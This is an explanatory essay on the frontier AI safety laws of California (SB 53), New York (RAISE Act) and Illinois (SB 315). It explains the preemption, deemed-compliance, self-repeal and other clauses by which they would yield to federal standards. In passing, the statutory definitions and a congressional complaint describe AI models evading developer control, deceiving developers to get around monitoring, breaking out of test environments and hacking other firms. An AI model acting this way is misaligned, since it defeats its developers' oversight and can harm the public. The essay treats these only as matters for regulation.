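# State frontier AI laws that yield to a future federal standard

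## Who can regulate frontier AI in the United States

Both Congress and the fifty state legislatures can pass laws on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States. As of December 2026, Congress has passed no comprehensive law on frontier AI, the small class of most advanced models. Its members have proposed several competing bills, which differ in how much they would let states regulate.

California, New York and Illinois have each passed their own safety law for companies that build frontier AI models. Each law contains a *yielding clause*, a provision that lets a federal standard substitute for part of the state's rule. A legislature's reasons for writing one depend on what the three laws regulate and on how American law treats cases where a state and the federal government regulate the same thing.

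### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

The three laws share nearly all their definitions, because New York and Illinois borrowed California's. The California statute, SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a *foundation model* as an AI model with broad training data, a general purpose and the ability to adapt to a wide range of tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are examples. A *frontier model* is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 (a hundred million billion billion) computing operations, such as additions and multiplications, including any later training that the developer adds to an existing model. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million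 in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Only these companies have the heaviest duties.

The threshold measures the size of a training effort, which a company can work out in advance, rather than how dangerous the resulting model is. California's legislators acknowledged this limit in the statute's findings, writing that models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. They also required the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions.

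The danger these laws address is narrow and very large. *Catastrophic risk* means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
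- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evade the control of its developer or its user.

The definition excludes lawful federal government activity and information already publicly available in similar form. It also does not cover biased hiring software or chatbots that harm children, though states have addressed these in separate legislation.

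Developers must report *critical safety incidents* to the state. These include harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, and theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine what the model does) that results in death or injury. Only one kind of incident requires no harm. It occurs when a model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behavior, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. As the statute is worded, a model that breaks out of its test environment, injures nobody and causes no billion-dollar loss is reportable only if it used this kind of deception.

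### What the three laws require

The laws in California, New York and Illinois share the same core requirements. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it assesses and mitigates catastrophic risk, protects unreleased weights from theft and responds to incidents. By the time it releases a new frontier model, a developer must publish a *transparency report* on the model's intended uses and restrictions, and a large developer must add summaries of its risk assessments. Developers must report critical safety incidents to a state agency within 15 days of discovery in California and within 72 hours in the other two states. Each state's attorney general can sue for civil penalties. California caps these at $1 million per violation, according to *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*, a comparison by the Washington think tank Future of Privacy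 Forum. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

None of the three laws specifies which tests a company must run or how much risk is too much. Each developer chooses its own methods and must follow what it has published. *New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI Laws* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes this approach with California's own phrase, "trust but verify".

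California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amended version on March 27, 2026 (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The negotiations made the law much milder. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million and $30 million. The final law drops the ban, lowers those penalties to $1 million and $3 million, and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

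Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but two of its main duties don't start until January 1, 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's guide *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. These are the duty to publish a framework and a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. In December 2026, California's is the only one of the three laws in force.

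### How federal law displaces state law

States have a general power to pass public safety laws without federal permission. The Constitution limits this power even when Congress has not acted. Under the dormant Commerce Clause, courts strike down state laws that discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade out of proportion to any local benefit. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks New York's law is more likely than California's SB 53 to survive a challenge on this ground, because it covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. SB 53 has no such territorial limit.

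*Preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, is the limit that matters most for yielding clauses. It rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land." The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides preemption into express and implied, and divides implied preemption into field and conflict preemption.

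*Express preemption* occurs when a federal statute or regulation explicitly displaces state law. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would have expressly preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress had enacted it, courts would have had to decide only which state laws it preempted.

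*Field preemption* does not require an express preemption clause. According to a one-page guide from Duke University (2022), it can arise when federal legislation is so complete that it leaves the states nothing to add, or when the federal interest in the subject is overwhelmingly dominant. In *Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956), the state had prosecuted a man under its own sedition law. The Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania could not enforce that law because Congress had already taken over the subject with the Smith Act, the federal sedition law.

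*Conflict preemption* overrides a state rule that clashes with a particular federal one, either because nobody could obey both or because the state rule would defeat the federal rule's purpose. The second kind is called obstacle preemption, and *Geier v. American Honda* (2000) is a well-known example. A driver whose 1987 Honda had no airbag sued the maker under local negligence law. The Supreme Court ruled against her because the federal safety standard of the time was meant to let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint, and a local duty to fit airbags would have taken that choice away.

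Congress can make a federal standard a *floor*, which states may exceed, a *ceiling*, which they may not, or both. Suppose Congress required developers to report critical safety incidents within ten days. If that were a floor, New York and Illinois could still require reports within 72 hours, while California's 15-day limit would hardly matter, since every developer would have to report to the federal government sooner. If it were also a ceiling, New York and Illinois could no longer enforce their 72-hour deadlines.

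Congress can secure a floor, a minimum standard that states may exceed, with a *savings clause*, a provision that exempts specified state laws from preemption. A federal law can also set a ceiling, which states may not exceed, without explicit wording. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023) lists state laws that go beyond a ceiling Congress meant to set among the obstacles to federal purposes. A bill's sponsors therefore have reason to state which they intend, and some do. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls her proposal for frontier AI "a floor – not a ceiling".

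### Why an executive order is not enough

In December 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers excessive. Under the Supremacy Clause, an executive order, which is an instruction to the federal government, can override a state law only if the Constitution, a federal statute or a treaty already gives the president the power to do so. No statute gives the president the power to cancel state AI laws, and two attempts in Congress to bar state AI regulation failed in 2025.

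An order can, however, direct federal agencies to act. This one created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and attached conditions to some federal funds. The task force still has to persuade a court, and the funding conditions can cost a state money but can't invalidate its law. The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a disclosure standard that would preempt state ones. A federal regulation can preempt state law if Congress has given the agency authority over the subject. Phillips-Robins and Singer think the commission probably lacks that authority, and point out that it has never issued rules of this sort for AI developers.

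A federal agency might publish nonbinding guidance on transparency and reporting. That guidance could not preempt state law, but a state could choose to accept compliance with it in place of compliance with the state's own rule. A yielding clause can work where preemption cannot because the state itself decides to yield, rather than having its law displaced by the federal government.

### Overlapping duties and an unregulated danger

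A developer sells the same model in every state, so each new state law adds to its duties. If a large developer has a critical safety incident in February 2027, it must report to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general within 72 hours. By then it must also have filed ownership statements in New York, which requires renewal every two years, and in Illinois, which requires it every year. It pays a share of what each of those two states spends on running its program. A separate federal reporting rule would add one more report on the same incident.

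The industry's allies in Congress worry mostly about how many more state laws could follow. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, backs a House bill with uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", in a statement that Capitol Releases published. So far the state laws are much more uniform than that phrase suggests. Phillips-Robins and Singer argued in February 2026 that New York had copied California so closely that developers did not yet face the extra burden that advocates of preemption had predicted. The Illinois audit requirement has weakened that argument somewhat. Even so, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as using the same core template, and Morrison Foerster advises developers preparing for the Illinois law to inventory the documents they prepared for the other two states. One framework can probably serve for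 all three. The added burden comes from the separate deadlines and filings and, from 2028, the audit.

Another objection to state laws is that the strictest state in effect sets the rule for people in other states, who have no vote there, because few companies would keep one safety process for California and a laxer one for Ohio.

States defend their laws by arguing that nobody else is regulating frontier AI adequately. Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) justifies the law by "the failure of the federal government to enact comprehensive, sensible AI policy". The findings in SB 53 add that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. In November 2026, Jacobs similarly complained that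 companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. However, Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt whether the states have the expertise to enforce these laws well, and they observe that neither the California nor the New York law gives officials a framework for analyzing the incident reports they receive.

Yielding clauses are meant to keep a state rule in force while there is no federal one and to reduce overlap once there is. When a federal standard at least as strict exists, a developer can satisfy the state by meeting that standard. The state does not have to accept a weaker federal rule unless Congress preempts its law. Developers get less certainty from this than they would from a federal ceiling, because they depend on officials in three states to agree that the federal standard is strict enough.

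## The kinds of clause by which a state law gives way

Because a state chooses to yield, its legislators also choose the terms. They can suspend a state rule or end it permanently, and they can let an agency or developers decide or make the change automatic. They can do this through five kinds of statutory provision. Governors can also make a political promise to conform later, without a statute.

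| Kind | What triggers it | Who acts | How much gives way | Can the state rule return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption disclaimer | Federal law preempts the state law | Nobody; courts settle disputes | Only the preempted part | Yes, once the preemption ends |
| Deemed-compliance clause | A federal standard that the state accepts | Usually a state agency, then each developer | The duties the clause covers, for developers that use it | Yes, if the agency or the developer withdraws |
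| Self-repeal clause | A stated federal event | Nobody, unless the clause names someone | Usually the whole law | Only if the legislature passes it again |
| Sunset date | The calendar | Nobody | Whatever provision carries the date | Only if the legislature passes it again |
| Alignment duty | A new federal definition | An agency, and usually the legislature | Definitions only | Yes, by the same process |
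| Political promise | A comparable federal program | Governors, legislatures and agencies | Whatever they decide | Yes; the promise binds nobody |

### Preemption disclaimers

A *preemption disclaimer* states that a law does not apply where federal law preempts it. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provides that the act "shall not apply to the extent that it is preempted by federal law."

The disclaimer involves no procedure. If a developer and the state's attorney general disagree about whether Congress has preempted a duty, a judge decides, just as one would without the disclaimer. The words "to the extent" matter more, because they limit the disclaimer to what Congress has preempted. If Congress preempted only state rules on incident reporting, developers would still have to publish their safety frameworks in California.

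The state rule returns if Congress repeals the preempting law. This would probably be true even without a disclaimer, because preemption makes a state law unenforceable but does not repeal it. In *Tua v. Carriere* (1886), the Supreme Court held that Louisiana's insolvency law, which a federal bankruptcy act had suspended, took effect again without being reenacted when Congress repealed that act.

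### Deemed-compliance clauses

A deemed-compliance clause treats a company that meets a named federal standard as meeting the state rule, which stays in force. Under the incident-reporting section of California's law, a developer that meets an accepted federal standard for such reporting "shall be deemed in compliance with this section".

Under the clause, a state agency first makes a *designation*, a formal decision that a particular federal law, regulation or guidance document qualifies. A developer then tells the agency that it intends to comply by meeting the federal standard. From then on, meeting that standard satisfies the state rule, and failing to meet it violates state law. The developer can return to the state's own rule at any time, and the agency must withdraw the designation if the federal standard stops qualifying.

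Because California's clause includes guidance documents, it can turn voluntary federal advice into an enforceable duty. A company normally breaks no federal law by ignoring federal guidance. But once California has designated a guidance document and a developer has elected to follow it, the state can seek penalties if the developer does not comply.

A legislature can also leave out the designation, as Illinois's SB 3444 did. That bill, introduced in February 2026, is separate from SB 315, which became the state's frontier AI law. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people. A developer would have qualified if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

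A developer with a substantially similar safety protocol could instead have qualified by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements adopted under the European Union's AI Act, or by signing an agreement giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. The second route also required filing a certificate with the Illinois attorney general. Neither route required a state official to find that it was as strict as the Illinois requirements. Developers would not have had to wait for an agency decision, but the state would have lost the chance to reject a weak substitute.

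### Self-repeal clauses and sunset dates

A self-repeal clause ends the state law when a specified federal event occurs. SB 3444 contained a clause that would have ended the act as soon as a federal statute or regulation imposed "overlapping requirements for developers of frontier models".

The Illinois bill did not specify who would decide whether federal requirements overlapped with the state's, or how much overlap would end the state act. Suppose it had passed, and Congress had then required frontier developers to report serious incidents within ten days. That federal rule would not address liability for disasters. But if a model later contributed to a hundred deaths, the victims could argue that the rule had ended the Illinois act, and with it the developer's protection from liability. A court would have to decide whether the act was still in force on the day of the disaster.

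The self-repeal clause in SB 3444 also did not provide for reviving the act if Congress later repealed the federal law. The clause would have taken effect once Congress enacted a federal law, and a later repeal would not change the fact that Congress had enacted it. The most natural reading is that the Illinois act would have stayed repealed unless the legislature passed it again. Legislators could avoid this with a clause that suspends the state law only while the federal one remains in force.

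A sunset date ends a law, or part of one, on a fixed day, whatever else has happened. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) reprints part of the state's Freedom of Information Act in order to amend it, and the reprinted text contains an example. A provision exempting police license-plate reader information from public records requests ends with the sentence "This subsection (fff) is inoperative on and after July 1, 2028."

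A law with a sunset date expires on that date whether or not Congress has acted, so strictly speaking it does not yield to federal law. Legislators who expect a national rule within a few years can still use a sunset date as a rough substitute for a self-repeal clause. Nobody then has to argue about whether federal requirements overlap with the state's, but the legislature has to guess when Congress will act. If Congress acts before the sunset, the two laws overlap until that date, while a later federal law leaves a gap after the state rule lapses.

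### Alignment duties

An *alignment duty* requires state officials to bring a state law's definitions into line with federal ones. California's Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations from 2027, and in them it "shall align with a definition adopted in a federal law or regulation". The duty applies only to the extent that the federal definition is consistent with the purposes of SB 53. The department must also take into account definitions and thresholds that appear only in federal guidance or international standards, but it does not have to align with them.

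A change of definition can release a developer from every duty in the law. Suppose Congress defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^27 operations, ten times California's threshold. The department would have to recommend the higher figure unless it thought doing so was inconsistent with the purposes of SB 53. If legislators adopted it, a developer whose largest model was trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would no longer have to report incidents, publish transparency reports or do anything else under the act.

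Legislators could also ignore the recommendation, because the duty binds only the department. They could have written a stronger version by adopting the federal definition of a frontier model. California's coverage would then have changed each time Congress changed that definition, without a vote by the state legislature.

### Political promises

A political promise is a public commitment by state officials to conform to a federal program later. The best-known example comes from the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI), a group of northeastern states that limits carbon dioxide from power plants. According to RGGI's *Model Rule and MOU Versions*, the governors of Connecticut, Delaware, Maine, New Hampshire, New Jersey, New York and Vermont announced a memorandum of understanding on December 20, 2005.

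The governors agreed to limit carbon dioxide emissions from fossil-fuel generators of 25 megawatts or more, starting in 2009. The regional cap was 121.3 million short tons a year through 2014, falling by 10% by 2018 (RGGI, 2005). The governors also agreed to move their states into a comparable federal program if one was created.

Like a deemed-compliance clause, this undertaking depends on a judgment that the federal program is good enough, but no court could have held the governors to it. Fang (2006), commenting for the Edison Electric Institute, which represents shareholder-owned electric companies, objected that the memorandum was only a joint agreement among governors and "does not have the force of law". The binding limits on power plants came from the statutes and regulations that each state then adopted. If Congress had created a comparable program without preempting those rules, they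 would have stayed in force until each state changed or repealed them, and a power company could not have sued to make a state do so.

The states could easily alter or leave the agreement. In 2006, the heads of their environmental and energy agencies signed substantive amendments, and in November 2011 New Jersey withdrew. A state that could leave the whole agreement could as easily have ignored its promise about a federal program, though New Jersey's exit did not test that promise.

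The flexibility also helped the governors in 2005, who did not know what a federal climate program would look like. They could express an intention to join one without drafting a legal test for a law not yet written. Legislators who write a self-repeal clause have to draft such a test in advance. SB 3444 leaves "overlapping requirements" undefined, which suggests how hard that is.

### Moratoriums, reciprocity and backstop laws

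Three other arrangements affect which rules a company must follow, and people sometimes confuse them with yielding clauses.

A *federal moratorium* is an act of Congress that bars states from enforcing their laws on a subject, usually for a set number of years. It does not require the states' consent, and Congress can impose one without creating any federal standard. California's preemption disclaimer would cover a moratorium, since a moratorium preempts state law. Its deemed-compliance clause would not help a developer if there were no federal standard to designate. The self-repeal clause in SB 3444 would have taken effect only if Congress had also imposed requirements on developers. When a moratorium expires, states can again enforce any laws they have not repealed.

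*Reciprocity between states* means that one state accepts compliance with another state's law. SB 3444 would also have treated a developer as compliant if it met "another state's substantially similar" framework, even if Congress never passed a law. Illinois would have accepted compliance with a sufficiently similar California law, but California would not have had to do the same for the Illinois law.

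Lawyers also call deemed compliance with federal standards "reciprocity". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), for example, calls New York's deemed-compliance clause a "federal reciprocity provision". However, compliance with California's or Illinois's law does not count under New York's clause, and no federal agency has to accept New York's reports in return.

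A *backstop law* works in the opposite direction from a yielding clause, copying a federal rule into state law so that the rule survives if the federal government drops it. Vermont passed one for appliance efficiency in 2017, adopting the federal standards in effect that January. While a federal appliance standard is in force, federal law generally prevents states from enforcing their own for the same product, so a backstop of this kind has no practical effect until the federal standard ends.

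A backstop would remain unenforceable if Congress abolished the federal standard but continued to forbid state ones. States cannot yet write a backstop for frontier AI because there is no comprehensive federal law to copy. A deemed-compliance clause offers similar protection in that the state rule is still there if the federal standard disappears, but the rule that then applies is the state's own rather than the federal one.

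### When a clause changes anyone's duties

There is a simple argument that yielding clauses matter less than they appear to:

1. If Congress preempts a state law, the law is unenforceable with or without a yielding clause.
2. If Congress sets only a floor, the state law stands and developers must obey both laws.
3. A yielding clause therefore changes legal duties only where Congress has not preempted the state law. Elsewhere its value is political.

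Federal preemption can stop a state from enforcing its law whether or not that law has a preemption disclaimer. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no disclaimer, but a federal law that preempted California's frontier AI rules would displace New York's just as completely. Whether a disclaimer matters is less clear when Congress preempts only part of a state law.

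A court then has to decide whether the rest of the law can stand. California's disclaimer is evidence that legislators wanted it to, but it adds little to the law's *severability clause*, which preserves the remainder if a court invalidates one part. New York's law also has a severability clause.

Other clauses can matter a great deal after partial preemption. If Congress preempted state rules on incident reporting but left states free to require safety frameworks, California's deemed-compliance clause would give developers no relief from the remaining duties, because it covers only incident reporting. The Illinois clause covers the whole act, so it could still provide some relief if federal law met the state's conditions, which include an audit requirement. A self-repeal clause like the one in SB 3444 could end a state's entire law, including duties that Congress had deliberately left in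 place.

Developers and states may also disagree for years about what Congress has preempted. If a federal law barred state rules on "the development of AI models", it would be unclear whether a state could still require a report after a model had caused a death. A preemption disclaimer would not help a developer decide whether to report, because it leaves open what is preempted. A developer that stopped reporting and later lost in court could owe civil penalties. If the state had already designated the federal reporting standard, the developer could follow that standard and avoid penalties however the court ruled.

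A deemed-compliance clause might even make obstacle preemption less likely. If a federal agency let developers report incidents confidentially to encourage early and frank reports, requiring a separate report to the state could undermine that purpose. If the state accepted the federal report instead, a court would have less reason to find a conflict. New York's clause might not avoid the conflict, because developers using the federal route must still send the state copies of their reports. This reasoning does not apply to express or field preemption, neither of which depends on a conflict.

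The effect of self-repeal can also outlast that of preemption. Either one makes a state law unenforceable while the federal statute is in force. But a law that has repealed itself stays repealed if Congress later repeals the federal statute, whereas a preempted law can take effect again, as Louisiana's insolvency law did.

The claim about floors is correct, and it explains most of the practical value of deemed compliance. If a federal floor required reports within 48 hours, a developer that met it would report faster than any of the three states requires. It would still have to report to each state separately, because reporting to a federal agency does not satisfy a duty to report to a state one. A deemed-compliance clause can remove that duplication, including where the only federal standard is agency guidance.

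A preemption disclaimer has almost no legal effect. Deemed compliance has effect mainly where state law survives, though it can also protect developers while courts decide what survives, and it may sometimes help a state rule survive. Self-repeal can have effect anywhere, including where Congress wanted the state law to continue.

The evidence for the political value of these clauses is thin. OpenAI supported SB 3444, while its competitor Anthropic backed a different Illinois bill, according to Fortune (2026). In May 2026, after heavy criticism of the bill's liability shield, OpenAI told the state Senate that it did not support the shield. In its testimony, reproduced in *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026), the company said it had backed the bill partly because it offered "a pathway toward harmonization with emerging national standards". This shows that a large developer was willing to cite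 a federal route as a reason for supporting a state bill. It is weaker evidence of the company's motives, because OpenAI was explaining itself while retreating from an unpopular position.

The Illinois General Assembly's status page, *SB3444* (2026), records that the Senate sent the bill back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. A day earlier, the Senate had passed SB 315, which has a deemed-compliance clause, by 52 votes to 5. The House passed it 110–0 the following week, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The bills differed on liability as well as on how they would yield to federal law, so it is unclear from the votes whether the choice of clause influenced any legislator.

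## What the California, New York and Illinois laws say

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois each contain a deemed-compliance clause, which treats a developer that follows an accepted federal standard as complying with state requirements. The three clauses share whole sentences but cover very different amounts of state law. In California and New York, the clause covers only the rules on reporting critical safety incidents. The Illinois clause would cover the entire act, but the state accepts only a federal standard that includes independent audits. As of December 2026, no state appears to have accepted a federal standard.

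### California's clause

California's clause is in section 22757.13 of the state's Business and Professions Code, the part of SB 53 that deals with critical safety incidents. Subdivision (h) leaves the decision to the Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the state's response to disasters. In the California Legislature's wording, the office "may adopt regulations designating" federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that meet two conditions:

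- they contain standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own;
- they are intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk.

The federal standard does not have to require any report to California.

The word "may" lets the office decline to designate a federal standard, even one that is plainly stricter than the state's. SB 53 sets no deadline for considering a federal standard. Because the office must act by regulation, it would ordinarily have to publish a proposal and take public comments before designating one.

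A designation affects a developer only after the developer declares to the office, under subdivision (i), that it intends to comply by meeting the federal standard. The state then deems the developer in compliance "to the extent that" it meets that standard. For example, if the designated standard requires reports within ten days, and a developer reports two incidents on time and a third after forty days, it has violated California law only on the third.

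SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the attorney general can seek civil penalties only from large frontier developers. A smaller developer that broke the designated federal standard would therefore violate SB 53 without owing a civil penalty under it. The same is true of a smaller developer that ignored the state's own reporting rule.

Subdivision (j) requires the office to revoke a designation once the federal standard no longer meets the conditions. This could happen if a federal agency relaxed its rule or if California tightened its own, since the test compares the federal standard with what the state section requires. SB 53 gives developers no grace period after a revocation, so the 15-day state deadline would apply again immediately.

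### What a California developer would still owe

Deemed compliance under SB 53 applies only to section 22757.13. That section mainly requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, and to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers can meet both requirements through the federal route.

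The safety framework, the transparency report and the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk are in section 22757.12, so the federal route does not affect them. The whistleblower protections are in a different code, the Labor Code.

Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Section 22757.13 requires the Office of Emergency Services to set up a confidential channel for these summaries, but the duty to send them is in section 22757.12. A developer on the federal route would therefore still have to send them.

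Federal standards can still affect the other duties indirectly. A large developer must describe in its framework how it incorporates national and international standards, and must then follow that framework. If it writes a federal testing standard into the framework and later ignores that standard, the state can seek penalties even without any designation. Developers may also redact published documents to comply with federal law or protect national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. New York and Illinois have the same two provisions.

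Under California's arrangement, the state may learn less about incidents. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly anonymized report on the incidents it has reviewed. If developers reported only to a federal agency, those incidents could be missing from it. The office may send its own reports to the federal government, but SB 53 could not require a federal agency to send reports to the state.

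### Definitions, federal contracts and preemption

Section 22757.14(b)(1) requires the Department of Technology to align its recommendations with federal definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". If Congress adopted a broader definition of a reportable incident, the department would not have to recommend that California match it.

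New York and Illinois officials must also recommend updates to their laws in yearly reports, starting in 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Neither state requires those recommendations to follow federal definitions.

Section 5 of SB 53 adds two exceptions that need no designation and apply to the whole act. Section 5(d) suspends any part of the act that "strictly conflicts" with a frontier developer's contract with a federal body. It could matter more than the preemption disclaimer in section 5(e), which has little legal effect for the reasons given earlier.

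A military contract might forbid a developer to tell outsiders about any failure of a model on a classified network. If such a failure caused a death, the developer could not both obey the contract and report to California, so the state's reporting duty would not apply. If the contract only required an additional report to the military, the developer would still have to report to California, because it could send both reports.

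Unlike the deemed-compliance clause, this exception does not require a state official to find that the contract protects the public as well as the state rule does, or require the contract to address catastrophic risk at all. A federal agency and the developer set its terms. The word "strictly" is the main safeguard against contracts that displace more of the act than they need to.

### The governor's signing message

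Newsom explained his view of the clause in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025), which he sent to the state Senate the day he signed SB 53. He wrote that if the federal government adopts standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", further action will be needed to align the two and spare businesses duplicate or conflicting requirements. He added that SB 53 meets this obligation by authorizing a compliance pathway for incident reporting.

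For anything more, Newsom encouraged legislators to watch for federal standards and align state law with them, "all while maintaining the high bar established by SB 53." This supports the narrow reading of the clause, because he would have had less reason to ask the legislature to follow up if he thought the clause already covered safety frameworks and transparency reports.

The message does not specify what California should do about a federal standard weaker than SB 53, except that legislators should keep the high bar. It is also not binding, and Newsom's term ends in January 2027. A later governor or legislature can take a different view.

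### New York's clause

New York's clause copies most of California's wording because of political negotiations over the bill. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the bill with California's law or veto it. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then agreed on a version that took much of its text from California's law but kept several provisions of the original bill.

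The codified clause, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), leaves the decision to the new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The terms match California's. The office "may" designate a federal standard by regulation if it meets the same two conditions, a developer has to declare its intent, and the office must revoke the designation if the standard no longer qualifies.

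The scope is also the same as California's, although the wording differs. New York's clause deems a developer in compliance with "subdivision three", which contains only the 72-hour report and the 24-hour warning. California's phrase, "in compliance with this section", would also have excused developers from sending summaries of internal-use risk assessments, because New York put that duty in the same section as incident reporting. The duties concerning the framework, the transparency report, the internal-use summaries, the ownership statement and the fees still apply.

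New York's main addition is that developers on the federal route must send the state copies of their federal incident reports when they send the originals. Developers don't have to write a separate report, and the state learns of each incident as soon as federal officials do. When the law was signed, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* listed wider access to incident reports among the law's advantages over California's.

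The copies could create a conflict if a federal agency wanted reports kept secret. The New York State Senate's *A. 9449* has exceptions for academic research at accredited colleges and a state-backed computing consortium, but none for conflicting federal contracts. A developer whose military contract forbade it to send the copy would have to argue that federal law preempts New York's requirement.

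The New York State Senate's *Section 1429* (2026) also lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as information about what happened after an incident. A developer relying on a federal standard would probably have to meet any such requirements too, because deemed compliance covers only subdivision three.

### Illinois's clause

The Illinois clause, section 17 of SB 315, is titled "Interoperability". It reuses California's sentences but changes who must act, what the federal standard must contain and how much of the state law that standard can replace.

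Illinois's emergency management agency, consulting the attorney general, "shall designate" qualifying federal standards on its website. The law sets no deadline, and the agency has nothing to designate unless a federal standard meets every condition. If the agency refused to list a standard that did, a developer could argue in court that the agency was breaking the law. That argument would be hard to make in California and New York, whose laws use "may" instead of "shall."

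An Illinois designation also takes more from the federal side. The federal standard must satisfy these conditions:

- its incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, those of the Illinois act;
- it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk "in ways that are substantially equivalent to this Act";
- it requires large frontier developers to undergo independent audits, with requirements substantially equivalent to, or stricter than, those of Illinois.

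The audit condition does not quite match the audit that Illinois requires. The Illinois audit covers compliance with section 10, which contains the framework, the transparency report and related duties. A qualifying federal audit must cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and its reporting of critical safety incidents, which Illinois regulates in section 15. Illinois also does not require audits until 2028, but a federal standard would have to require them to qualify even in 2027.

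In return, a developer that declares its intent and meets the federal standard "shall be deemed in compliance with this Act". Taken literally, this covers the framework, the transparency report, the internal-use summaries, the state audit, the incident reports, the annual ownership statement, the fees and the whistleblower section.

The conditions do not expressly require a federal standard to include all those things. For example, a federal law could require incident reports and audits, which the conditions explicitly call for, without requiring developers to publish a framework. The agency could reject that law for not addressing catastrophic risk in ways equivalent to the Illinois act, but this would depend on how the agency reads that general phrase.

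The text favors a broad reading of the clause, because the words "to the extent" refer to how far the developer meets the federal standard, and the clause has no limit by subject. Someone could still argue from those words that a federal standard on reporting and audits would satisfy only the state's duties on reporting and audits. Even under the broad reading, some whistleblower protection would survive, because SB 315 also amended a separate statute, the Illinois Whistleblower Act, to bar employers from retaliating against employees who disclose violations of the AI law.

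Illinois has a weaker provision for ending a designation than California or New York. If a federal standard stops qualifying, the Illinois agency must issue "updated guidance documents" on its website, but the clause does not mention revoking the designation, and it provides that deemed compliance lasts until the developer withdraws its declaration. A developer might therefore claim that it could keep following a weakened federal standard. The agency could answer, with good reason, that a standard it had removed from its list was no longer "designated", but California and New York avoided this dispute by stating the effect of revocation.

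Under the enacted Illinois clause, compliance with a substantially equivalent federal law satisfies Illinois law only after the agency designates the federal law and the developer then files a declaration. Thompson Coburn, a law firm, advises that this happens "automatically", but a developer that assumed equivalence was enough and skipped the declaration would still have to meet all of the Illinois requirements.

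SB 315 contains neither a preemption disclaimer nor an exception for federal contracts.

### The three clauses compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Scope: state duties that the federal route satisfies | Incident reporting only | Incident reporting only | The whole act |
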